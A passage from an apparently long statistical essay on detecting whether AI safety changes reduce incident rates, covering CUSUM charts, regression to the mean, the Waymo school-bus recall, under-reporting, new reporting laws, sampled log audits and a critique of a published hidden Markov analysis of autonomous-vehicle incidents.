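Mütze and colleagues adapted both rules to negative binomial counts. Their method kept false alarms at the intended rate in trials with around 1,000 patients per group. With roughly 100 per group and widely scattered counts, it gave too many false alarms even with a single look, and repeated looks made this worse because the early ones used even less data. They corrected this by estimating the variance as if the groups did not differ and taking stricter thresholds from a t-distribution or from random reshuffling of the data. A monthly incident series is far shorter than any series they tested, so an analyst should check the chosen rule by simulation.

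A *control chart* is designed for continuous watching. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the monthly evidence and returns to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(g_L/g_H)).

The CUSUM signals when S_t passes a threshold h. In the running example, S_t rises to 0.37 in month 3 and 0.91 in month 5, and returns to zero a month later both times. In the six months after the safety change, it is 1.10, 0.91, 2.56, 3.11, 3.29 and 4.39. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) describes a negative binomial CUSUM for disease outbreaks and applies it to weekly reports of a type of salmonella in Germany. In that application, with a threshold of 4 for detecting a doubling, the chance of a false alarm within a year was below 10 per cent. The same threshold would give a signal in month 12 of our series.

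*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites the result that, for a given average time between false alarms, no method has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM. When false alarms are rare, that delay is roughly ln γ/D, where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and D is the average information, in nats, that each observation gives about the change. With monthly counts, one false alarm in ten years means γ = 120, so detecting a halving of the incident rate takes 4.8/0.73, or about six and a half months. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to a language model that starts to make things up partway through an answer. There, each token (a word or part of a word) provides about 3.5 nats, nearly as much information as five months of incident counts.

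The chart's false-alarm rate also depends on whether the assumed old rate is right. If the true mean before the change was 15 rather than 20, S_t falls by an average of only 0.18 a month instead of 1.09, and false alarms become much more common.

If the model and prior are right, a Bayesian filtered probability of 0.9 that the incident rate has fallen means the same thing however often the analyst checks it. But if a regulator announces an improvement the first time the probability passes 0.9, the chance of a false announcement about a system whose rate never changes grows with every month of monitoring.

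### Repairs that follow bad months

Estimates of the old rate are likely to be too high, because developers tend to act when incidents are frequent. Suppose a system has a constant mean of 20 incidents a month, with α = 0.2, and the developer changes something whenever a month has 29 or more. About 18 per cent of months qualify, and they average 36 incidents. If the change has no effect, the following month still averages 20, so incidents appear to fall by 45 per cent because of *regression to the mean*. Averaging over longer periods reduces this effect. With six months on each side, and only the last month before the change selected for being bad, the apparent fall is 12 per cent.

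The simplest correction is to drop the month that prompted the change. Without month 6, the first part of the running example averages 18.2, the fall is 45 per cent instead of 50, and the difference shrinks from 2.3 to 1.9 standard errors. This works if the scatter is independent and the developer reacted only to the latest month. In disease surveillance, the improved outbreak detector in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* similarly leaves the most recent 26 weeks out of its baseline by default, so that an outbreak already under way doesn't distort the comparison.

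Road engineers have the same problem, because they usually rebuild a junction after a run of crashes. Their standard solution is the *empirical Bayes* method, which combines a site's own record with the average of similar sites. *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021) traces the method to British researchers in 1981 and to later refinements by the engineer Ezra Hauer. The Highway Safety Manual's *Appendix to HSM Part C* (2009) sets out the procedure, and *Estimating safety empirical Bayes method tutorial* argues that it should be standard practice.

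For AI systems, let m be the average monthly count of comparable systems, τ the variance of the lasting differences between them as a share of m², and s² the variance of a system's monthly counts around its own mean. The best estimate of what would have happened without the repair is

m + B × (own average − m), with B = τm² / (τm² + s²/n).

If s² equals the Poisson variance m, then 1 − B = 1/(1 + τnm), which is the weight usually given to the group average in road safety studies. Suppose comparable systems average 15 incidents a month, and our system averaged 20 a month over the six months before the change and 10 a month afterwards.

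| Source of the differences | Expected count without the repair | Fall credited to the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting (τ = 0.2), with Poisson scatter | 19.7 | 49% |
| Lasting (τ = 0.2), with fleeting scatter (α = 0.2) | 19.1 | 48% |
| Mostly fleeting (τ = 0.05, α = 0.2) | 17.6 | 43% |
| Entirely fleeting (τ = 0) | 15 | 33% |

The correction depends on how much of the excess would have lasted. A system with weak safeguards stays worse than its peers until someone fixes it, so its high counts are a fair baseline, but an excess from one unlucky month will disappear by itself. The road-safety formula treats only Poisson scatter as luck and assumes that the rest of each site's excess will last. Applying it unchanged to AI incidents would correct too little.

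The formula handles temporary bad spells even less well. It cannot distinguish six months in a high-rate regime from a lasting defect, so it leaves nearly all of the excess in place. In the switching model, with a 0.95 chance of staying in either regime, the excess over the long-run mean shrinks by a tenth each month. After a month in the high-rate regime, the expected count without any repair is 19.5 one month later, 17.7 six months later and 16.4 a year later. Waiting before starting the comparison would make matters worse, because the expected count would have fallen further on its own by then. Several years of earlier counts would help by showing how often such spells had ended by themselves.

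The method also needs a reference group. Highway agencies can compare a junction with many others of the same type, but few AI systems share the same uses, users and reporting. Even in road safety, analysts often include the site they are studying in the group average. *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* notes that this uses the same data twice. In a group of five AI systems, one system's bad record would noticeably raise the average it is compared with.

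### A repair with a known date

Waymo's school-bus recall shows that a before-and-after comparison can be hard even when the date and cause are known. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software determined that they were in its way. Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

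The school district in Austin, Texas, records violations with cameras on its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 by Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November, or about 1.5 a week. The Independent reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, with the latest on 12 January. That makes five in the eight weeks after the rollout, or 0.6 a week.

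If these were Poisson counts with an unchanged rate, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of five or fewer of the 24 violations falling in the later period. But that period included Thanksgiving and Christmas. If schools were closed for three of the eight weeks, the later rate was 1.0 per school week, and the probability rises to 27 per cent. Overdispersion would raise it further. The counts from those eight weeks could not show whether the correction had worked.

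There was also no clear date separating the periods before and after the software update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter describing its software updates. The rollout was still under way, so those cars may not yet have had the new software.

Some violations had causes that the correction could not have removed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), preliminary findings from the US transport accident investigator, describes one from 12 January. The car stopped and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Counting such cases together with those caused by the original fault makes the repair's effect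 on the total smaller, so it takes longer to detect. Sorting incidents by cause would help if the analyst applied the same rules to both periods.

In November 2026, a year after the rollout, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the correction complete (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Several months of school without a citation would be much stronger evidence than those first eight weeks, if violations were still as likely to lead to a citation.

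### Staggered rollouts and comparison series

A developer can avoid much of the wait by first giving the repair to only some users. Software companies routinely do this in *canary tests*, which *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes as controlled experiments that randomly assign users to the current version or a new one. A jailbreak or a busy news month raises incidents in both groups, so the shared factor v cancels out of the comparison and no longer limits how much evidence each month can provide.

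If half the users get the repair and it does nothing, each new incident is equally likely to come from either group. If the repair halves the rate, only a third of incidents come from the repaired group. The likelihood ratio for a halved rate against no effect starts at 1 and is multiplied by 2/3 for each incident in the repaired group and by 4/3 for each one in the other group. When the repair does nothing, the average multiplier is exactly 1, which guarantees that the ratio has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds even if the analyst checks the ratio after every incident. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix uses tests with the same kind of guarantee to stop faulty releases early.

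If the repair really halves the incident rate, each incident adds 0.057 nats of evidence on average, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 53 incidents. In the running example, the two groups would have 10 and 5 incidents a month, so the test would take about three and a half months. With a hundred times the use, it would take about a day. At any scale, withholding the repair from half the users during the test allows about 18 reported incidents that a full rollout would have prevented.

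The design works only if someone can tell which version produced each incident. Developers can find this in their logs, but news-based databases usually don't include it. A single user who reports 30 bad conversations adds 30 incidents to one group, so it may be better to count affected users. If the repaired version refuses a request, the user may try again through an account that still has the old one, which would make the repair look more effective than it is.

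Some repairs can't be randomised user by user, but a developer can still introduce them region by region. If incidents fall in each region just after its own start date, a single external event is an unlikely explanation. If the developer draws the order of regions at random, it can also test the repair's effect without modelling the noise. Four regions have 24 possible orders, so if the actual order fits the counts better than all the others, the p-value is 1/24, or about 4 per cent. With three regions there are only six orders, so the test can never reach the 5 per cent level.

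If everyone has already received the repair, the remaining option is to compare against a similar system that didn't change. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Road Safety Performance Associated with Improved Traffic Signal Design* uses such a comparison group to estimate the general trend and the empirical Bayes correction to account for regression to the mean.

A comparison series adds its own random variation. If it averages 20 incidents a month and its random factor is unrelated to that of the repaired system, detecting a halving takes about 17 months of data both before and after the repair, instead of the 9 needed without a comparison. If the two systems share the factor completely, detection takes about 4 months on each side. The comparison makes the estimate more precise only if the systems share more than about five-eighths of the variance that α describes. Even when they share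 less, the comparison can help avoid mistaking a general decline for the effect of the repair.

Violations by other drivers in Austin would make a good comparison series for Waymo's. The same cameras record both, and school holidays affect both counts in the same way. On 12 January, a Waymo and five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus.

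## Under-reporting and changing exposure

So far the running example has assumed that use and reporting stayed constant, so any lasting change in the expected count had to come from a change in the incident rate. Few AI incident records meet that condition. A comparison series can correct for a burst of publicity that affects both series, but not for a change in reporting that affects only the repaired system.

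### One series, two explanations

In each regime the expected count is μ = qEλ, and the reporting probability q and the incident rate λ appear nowhere else in the model. If we multiply every rate by c and divide q by c, μ and the probability of every possible series of counts stay the same. Twenty reports may be 10 per cent of 200 incidents or 20 per cent of 100, and an analyst cannot tell which from the counts, even with more months of data. Since q cannot exceed one, there were at least 20 incidents if no report is false or duplicated.

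The running example therefore has two possible explanations, a halved incident rate or a halved reporting probability. Both take the expected count from 20 to 10, so the likelihood ratios, filtered probabilities and smoothed probabilities are identical under both. The filter still gives a probability of 0.87 for the lower regime in month 12, but if reporting fell, that regime is a period of poor reporting.

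An analyst can at least calculate how large a change in reporting would overturn the conclusion. The ratio of the true rates, new to old, is the ratio of the expected counts divided by the ratio of the reporting probabilities. With α = 0.2, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of expected counts was 0.28 to 0.91. If reporting fell by 9 per cent at the time of the safety change, the upper end of the interval for the ratio of true rates reaches 1, and the data are compatible with no improvement.

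A Bayesian analyst can include this doubt in the estimate by giving ln(q₂/q₁) a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The standard error of the log ratio of the rates is then √(0.30² + σ²). More months of data reduce the 0.30 but not σ. With σ = 0.35, which allows for a typical change in reporting of 30 to 40 per cent, a true halving of the rate stays within two standard errors of zero, however many months of data the analyst collects.

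### Constant under-reporting costs little

If the reporting probability q is constant, missing most of the incidents causes few problems. Let M be the expected number of true incidents in a month and v the month's random factor. Given v, the true count is Poisson with mean Mv. If each incident enters the record independently with probability q, the reported count is also Poisson, with mean qMv. Statisticians call this *thinning*. Since v is unchanged, the reported count is negative binomial with mean qM and the same α as the true count.

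The table shows how under-reporting affects the evidence that the rate has halved, assuming 200 true incidents a month and α = 0.2.

| Reporting probability | Expected reports before the halving | Nats per month | Months to reach 20 to 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 0.94 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.73 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.23 | 13 |

Under a Poisson model, raising reporting from 10 to 100 per cent would make each month ten times as informative. Under the negative binomial model here, it saves about one month. Complete records are useful for other reasons, such as learning the causes of rare and severe harms, but for detecting a change in the rate, the money is better spent on keeping q steady.

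The result depends on incidents entering the record independently of one another, which is doubtful for records built from the news. A flaw's victims may all be reported if a journalist discovers it, and otherwise none are. When reporting keeps or drops whole clusters, the ratio of variance to mean is the same as in the complete record, and α rises to α/q. For 200 true incidents with α = 0.2, the variance is 41 times the mean. Keeping a tenth of the clusters leaves a mean of 20 and a variance of 820, so α becomes 2. A month then provides only 0.09 nats of evidence, and reaching 20 to 1 takes 32 months instead of four. Individual user complaints are probably closer to independent thinning.

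### Reporting that changes

The number of AI failures reported depends heavily on who is looking for them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. A company that closed its support channel could therefore record up to 38 per cent fewer incidents without any change in safety, while better monitors would increase the number recorded.

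In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that more public attention to AI produces more entries in the AI Incident Database, but that individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect that growing under-reporting is much the stronger effect, but they have not measured either. Businesses that use AI internally also have a reason not to report failures, because disclosure harms their reputation.

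Company disclosures have a different problem, which is that the counts depend on the share of violations the company catches. Trout and colleagues combined the notices OpenAI received under EU platform rules, the moderation measures it took on its own initiative and its reports of child abuse material into one index. The index grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the index per message fell by about 12.5 per cent. If OpenAI caught the same share of violations in both years, the true rate per message fell by the same amount. If it doubled that share, the true rate fell by 56 per cent. The published figures are consistent with either.

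A repair can change q even when nobody changes how they report, because it changes the mix of incidents. If there are 100 obvious failures a month, of which users report 18 per cent, and 100 subtle ones, of which they report 2 per cent, there are 20 reports. A repair that removes half of the obvious failures and none of the subtle ones cuts reports to 11, a fall of 45 per cent, while true incidents fall by 25 per cent. Such repairs are likely to be common, since developers learn about failures from the same reports and fix the ones they can see.

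### Reporting duties that begin on a date

Laws that require reporting should eventually make q higher and steadier, but they also make it jump when they take effect. Some of the reporting duties in the European Union, California and New York have begun, and others have not.

In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The online copy of *Article 73* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education,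 and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for the duty to report incidents. The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act with its own reporting template.

Comparing report counts before and after a repair can mislead when the system is an older one. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its provider substantially modifies it after the starting date. A redesign that makes an old system safer could therefore also bring it under the reporting duty. If the incident rate halved while q, the share of incidents reported, rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the number of reports would rise by half.

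The regulation also splits incident records between two registers. Providers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will generally report to the European Commission's AI Office, which must pass the information to a national authority. An analyst who adds up both registers could count an incident twice.

California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. KPMG notes that if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert law enforcement or a public safety agency within 24 hours. According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description,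 and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include how much the model was used, so the required information alone is not enough to calculate an incident rate per unit of use.

The reports will probably also be few. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, summarises the law's threshold for catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Some critical safety incidents fall below that threshold, such as a death caused by stolen model weights, but these are also rare. If California received two reports a year, the evidence that the rate had halved would take about ten years to reach 20 to 1, even if the counts showed only Poisson variation.

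New York's duty has not yet begun. The governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident but sets a shorter deadline, which CIO Dive reported as 72 hours when the governor signed the original bill. Illinois has since enacted a third law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws could be short-lived, because a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

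When a reporting duty begins on a known date, an analyst can add a step in q at that date. This works if the safety change came several months earlier or later. If both fell in the same month, the two steps are the same variable and the counts determine only the sum of their effects. A record that the law does not affect, such as complaints through an unchanged support form, can then help separate them.

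### Models that estimate under-reporting

Several statistical models are meant to estimate the number of missing events. The counts alone cannot separate q from λ, so each model needs other information as well.

Winkelmann and Zimmermann's Poisson-logistic model (1993) uses explanatory variables. One variable, x, affects how often events happen and another, z, affects how often people report them:

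μ = e^(a + bx) × 1/(1 + e^(−(c + dz))).

The second factor is the reporting probability, q, which the logistic formula keeps between zero and one. The effects b and d are easy to separate if x and z are different variables that vary independently. The level of reporting is much harder to estimate. When q is small, it is close to e^(c + dz), and the expected count is close to e^(a + c + bx + dz), so the data determine only the sum a + c. The model can separate a from c only because the logistic curve flattens as q approaches one. At 10 per cent reporting, a change in z that doubles the odds of a report raises the expected count 1.82-fold, whereas an exponential would double it. Distinguishing the two curves requires very many counts and the assumption that the logistic formula is exactly right.

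A suitable z is also hard to find for AI incidents. Press coverage affects reporting, but it may also encourage copycats. The safety change itself could belong in both parts of the model, in which case the counts determine only its combined effect.

Fernández-Fontelo and colleagues (2016) use the order of the counts instead. In their model, each month's true count depends on the previous month's. The record is complete in some months, and in the others each event has the same chance q of being recorded. The complete months show the true level, so comparing the incomplete months with them gives an estimate of q. If some months average 20 incidents and others average 10, the model can treat the first group as complete and estimate q = 0.5 for the second. A switching model of the incident rate would instead treat the two groups as a high-rate and a low-rate regime. The under-reporting interpretation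 depends on the assumption that some months are complete, which may be reasonable for a notifiable disease but is hard to believe of any AI incident archive.

The most promising approach for AI is the hierarchical model that Stoner, Economou and Drummond Marques da Silva (2019) applied to tuberculosis in Brazil. They let the reporting rate depend on a local measure of how promptly patients received treatment. To set the overall rate, they used a prior based on the World Health Organization's estimates of the share of cases Brazil detects. The counts then show where and when reporting was better or worse than average. An AI regulator would need an equivalent estimate of q, and would need to repeat it after the safety change, because an earlier estimate can't show whether reporting has changed.

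### Matching databases and allowing for late reports

Two incomplete lists can provide such an estimate if an analyst matches their entries. Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 40 and 12 appear in both, so that list A contains 30 per cent of the incidents on list B. If the lists are independent, this share estimates list A's reporting probability, and the estimated total is 60/0.3 = 200. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and catching a second sample.

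The method's weak point is its assumption that the two lists are independent. If both draw on the news, a prominent incident is likely to appear in both and an obscure one in neither. If 100 prominent incidents each had a 50 per cent chance of appearing on each list, and 100 obscure ones had a 5 per cent chance, each list would have about 55 entries, with about 25 in common, and the method would estimate a total of about 120 instead of 200. Two lists built in different ways, such as user complaints and a developer's internal monitoring, would suit the method better.

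*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly existing archives cover one kind of incident. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children it collected, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC (a public repository of AI incidents and controversies) and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These counts can't be used for capture–recapture, which estimates the number of missing incidents from the overlap between archives, because Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates before counting, as suited their purpose. Researchers who merge archives could help a good deal by publishing which entries matched.

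Some incidents are missing only because they are recorded late, so the most recent months look safer than they were. For example, the AI Incident Database (2026) lists an incident of 18 March 2026 among those it numbered between May and July.

The correction requires each incident's date of occurrence and date of entry. The analyst uses older months to estimate G(d), the share of incidents that enter the record within d months of occurring. If μ is the expected count once reporting is complete, the expected count so far is μ × G(d), so the analyst adds ln G(d) to ln E in the offset.

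| Months since the incident month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share entered so far (invented) | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Entries so far, if the true trend is flat at 20 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Without the correction, an analyst would see the count fall by 60 per cent in three months. The latest month still provides some evidence after the correction. If the expected number of entries so far is 8 under the old rate and 4 under a halved one, the month adds 0.54 nats on average, compared with 0.73 when its record is complete. Dividing the latest count by 0.4 gives the right mean but hides the extra uncertainty, so it is better to keep the raw count and adjust the model.

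This correction assumes that G is stable. If the editors clear a backlog or a law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, incidents are recorded sooner, and the old correction makes faster entry look like a rise in incidents. The safest check is to repeat the comparison once the records for the months in question are complete.

### Dividing by exposure

Growth in use can hide an improvement in safety. If use grows by 8 per cent a month, it is 59 per cent higher after six months. If the incident rate per unit of use has halved, the count is then only 21 per cent lower, and after nine months it is back at its old level.

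The offset corrects for this growth if the analyst knows the exposure. If use of the system in the running example grows by 8 per cent a month and the incident rate halves at mid-year, a mean of 20 reports in the first half of the year falls to about 16 in the second. With α = 0.2, the drop in the raw counts is 0.8 standard errors. With the offset, the estimated drop in the rate is 2.4 standard errors, about the same as when use was constant.

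Use of frontier AI has grown faster than this. Trout and colleagues combined measures of ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, words processed and business spending into a usage index, which grew by roughly 350 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, if the incident rate halved, incident counts would return to their earlier level in five and a half months. Their incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawsuits. It grew by about 100 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80 per cent in two years.

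Trout and colleagues tested this result by removing one or two of the component series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants, and the exception relied on series with hardly any data for 2023. So the decline does not depend on a particular source, but the test cannot detect a bias that all the sources share. The analysis also has only three yearly values, and Trout and colleagues call it descriptive.

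One possible shared bias is that recorded incidents do not grow in proportion to use. An offset assumes that doubling E doubles the expected count, but the count may instead be proportional to E^b. The exponent would be below one if new users mostly made routine requests, or if an archive's editors could process only so many cases. It would be above one if a larger user base attracted more attackers. With b = 0.8 and use growing at 8 per cent a month, an analyst using an ordinary offset would find a 9 per cent fall in the rate over six months even if nothing had improved.

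In the figures from Trout and colleagues, usage grew 19.3-fold and incidents 3.8-fold. If reported incidents scale with usage to the power 0.45, that would explain the entire fall in incidents per unit of usage. Some effect of this kind is plausible because news coverage does not grow in proportion to use.

Estimating b from the counts seldom works. If use grows at a steady rate g, then ln E is a straight line in time, and

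ln μ = constant + (bg + r)t,

where r is any trend in qλ. The counts determine the sum bg + r, so a lower exponent and a falling rate give the same series. An analyst can separate them only if use sometimes jumps or drops for reasons unrelated to safety, such as school holidays or a price change.

Exposure is usually measured by a proxy. The usage index grew between 15-fold and 34-fold, depending on which component Trout and colleagues left out. Spread evenly over the two years, that is a difference of about 22 per cent every six months, enough to hide a modest improvement or create a false one. Token counts can also rise without more use, because newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer. A safety update that makes a model reason for longer would lower incidents per token even if users came to just as much harm.

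Errors in exposure that are independent from month to month are less harmful. If the measured exposure is typically wrong by 20 per cent, α rises from 0.2 to about 0.25, and the most evidence that one month can contribute for a halving of the rate drops from 0.97 to 0.78 nats. The error appears in the model as extra scatter, which suitably widens the interval. A proxy that drifts steadily away from true use does not widen the interval in this way, because the drift looks like a trend in the rate.

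### Auditing a random sample of logs

A developer can avoid most of these problems by drawing conversations at random from its own logs and checking each one for failures. The developer chooses how many conversations to check, so it knows the exposure exactly, and it counts the failures it finds whether or not anybody complained.

Suppose an audit examines a million conversations from before a safety change and finds 100 failures, then examines a million from after it and finds 50. If failures are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √(100 + 50), or 12.2, so z = 50/12.2 = 4.1. The 95 per cent interval for the fall in the rate is 30 to 64 per cent. The precision of the comparison depends on the number of failures, not the number of conversations. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving requires about 49 failures in the first sample. That takes about half a million conversations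 in each sample if one in 10,000 fails, and 49 million if one in a million fails.

The audit also gives an estimate of q, the share of incidents that are reported. If the system holds two million conversations a month, a rate of 100 failures per million means about 200 incidents a month, so an average of 20 reports implies that 10 per cent are reported. Suppose reports later fall to 10 a month while traffic stays the same. If a second audit finds 50 failures per million, the reporting rate is still 10 per cent and the system has become safer. If it still finds 100, the reporting rate has fallen to 5 per cent and safety has not changed.

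The independence assumption is as doubtful here as it is for monthly counts. One persistent user may cause many failures, and if failures come in groups of five, z drops from 4.1 to 1.8. Sampling users first, then their conversations, and counting affected users reduces this problem. A jailbreak that circulates for a month also raises the true failure rate for every sample from that month, and a larger sample does not remove this effect. Reported incidents vary partly because of such causes and partly because reporting varies, and an audit removes only the variation due to reporting.

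| Source of the scatter (α = 0.2) | When the auditor draws the two samples | z |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Any time | 4 |
| True failure rate only | One month before, one month after | 1.1 |
| True failure rate only | Six months before, six months after | 2.2 |
| True failure rate only | Old and new versions in the same months | 4 |

The last row assumes a canary test that randomly assigns users to the two versions. Without such a test, it is much better to spread a fixed number of conversations over several months than to take them all from one month.

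No team of people can read two million conversations, so a language model has to do the first pass. False alarms matter because failures are rare. If the model wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it flags about 1,100 conversations before the change and 1,050 after it, so a halving of real failures from 100 to 50 looks like a fall of less than 5 per cent. People can correct this by reading the 2,150 flagged conversations. Missed failures are harder to correct. If the model catches 80 per cent of failures before the change but only 60 per cent after it, because the remaining ones are subtler, the count drops from 80 to 30 and exaggerates the improvement. Reading a few thousand unflagged conversations would probably turn up none of the misses. Instead, the auditor can plant known failures, both obvious and subtle, in the sample and see how many the model catches.

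OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated from production traffic that an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of the company's own standards by 65 per cent in difficult mental health conversations. This before-and-after comparison is much closer to what a regulator needs than a count of news stories, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many failures were counted. With equal samples, a drop from 100 failures to 35 would give a 95 per cent interval of 49 to 76 per cent for the reduction, while a drop from 20 to 7 would give 17 to 85 per cent.

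Outsiders cannot repeat such an estimate without access to the logs, and conversations about mental health are among the most private data a company holds. For the systems the AI Office supervises, the EU's July 2026 regulation allows its officials to inspect a company's records and order it to retain data. They could therefore have an auditor draw the sample and publish only the number of conversations examined and failures found.

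## What has been found in actual AI incident records

An analyst without access to a company's logs has to work with public records. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied incidents in the AI Incident Database involving autonomous vehicles and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). They used a hidden Markov model for the vehicle incidents. Sophia Abraham, the first author, is not the Abraham whose 2021 paper measured how much data such models need.

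One classification, which adapts an idea from epidemiology, divides the course of a type of harm into six phases. The first four are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion and an "endemic" phase, in which incidents have become routine. In the last two, safeguards are containing the harm. Each phase would call for a different response from regulators.

### Six regimes for five values

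The vehicle series has 75 incidents in the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. No incidents occurred in 57 per cent of the months, and no month had more than four. Abraham and colleagues gave the model six regimes, one for each phase, and assumed counts within a regime follow a normal distribution.

This combination invalidated the fit. A normal distribution describes continuous quantities, and its density at the mean is 0.4 divided by its standard deviation, so the density grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks. The series takes only five values, 0 to 4, so maximum likelihood can centre a regime on each value and keep raising the likelihood by shrinking the standard deviation towards zero. The fitted densities exceeded 8 per observation, which requires a standard deviation of about 0.05 incidents. These regimes only repeat the counts, since the model is in the "two-incident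 regime" whenever there were two incidents.

A count distribution cannot fail in this way, because the probability of a count never exceeds one. Abraham and colleagues write that a Poisson or categorical model (one with a separate probability for each possible count) would suit the data better, and they leave it for future work. They kept six regimes to match the six phases, not because six fitted best. The failure had a limited effect on their conclusions, because they assigned the phases using separate rules based on each month's count and recent trend.

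Changing the distribution would not have been enough. Six regimes have 30 free transition probabilities, far more than 75 incidents can determine, and a categorical version could still give each of the five values its own regime. A two-regime negative binomial model would be much safer, but the data contain little for it to detect. When incidents are counted by the date they occurred, the monthly counts have a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, 54 per cent of months would have no incidents, close to the actual 57 per cent, and adding a dispersion parameter raised the log-likelihood by only 0.1.

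The order of the monthly counts adds little information about future counts. In the paper's best forecasting model, each incident above expectation this month raises next month's forecast by only about 0.05 incidents. This fits a slow drift in the mean much better than lasting regimes with clearly different rates.

Abraham and colleagues nevertheless describe "crisis-recovery cycles", in which incidents jump after a fatal crash and return to normal within 6 to 12 months. The evidence for these cycles is weak. Their clustering method puts one month with four incidents in its own category, the "extreme spike", but even if incidents followed a Poisson distribution with a constant mean of 0.62 per month, more than a third of 128-month periods would contain a month with at least four. The phase labels are also sensitive to where the boundaries are set. A month with a single incident is about 0.44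 standard deviations above the mean, so moving one boundary from 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations changes the label of 26 months from "endemic unmitigated" to "endemic mitigated".

Even with the right distribution, a safety improvement would take a long time to detect in this series. If the rate halved from 0.62 incidents a month, each month would add an average of 0.095 nats of evidence under a Poisson model, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 would take more than two and a half years.

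### Counting incidents or counting reports

The near-Poisson scatter depends on counting each incident once, in the month it happened. The database also holds 565 news reports about these 75 incidents, or 7.5 per incident. When Abraham and colleagues counted reports by date of publication, the variance was at least 12 times the mean. At 4.4 reports a month, that corresponds to an α of about 2.5, compared with 0.34 for incidents. The incident estimate has a standard error of about 0.28, so it is compatible with no extra scatter.

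With 7.5 reports per incident, repeated coverage alone would make the variance of report counts about 7.5 times the mean, and uneven coverage raises it further. A switching model fitted to the reports would probably show a high-rate regime in newspaper coverage after each famous crash.

The choice of date also reverses the trend. The expected number rose by 44 per cent for every 37 months or so (p = 0.007) when events were counted by date of incident, but fell steeply (rate ratio 0.357, p < 0.001) when the same events were counted by date of report. This is probably because a few early crashes, such as the one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, attracted far more articles than the later ones.

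Another result for the incident series cannot be right as published. A straight-line fit shows the monthly count rising by 0.006 each month, with a p-value of 0.775. That slope is almost exactly what the 44 per cent figure implies, and with a variance of 0.75 over 128 months it would be nearly three standard errors from zero, which is inconsistent with such a high p-value. The p-value may have been calculated for a shorter period.

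### News coverage against compulsory collision reports

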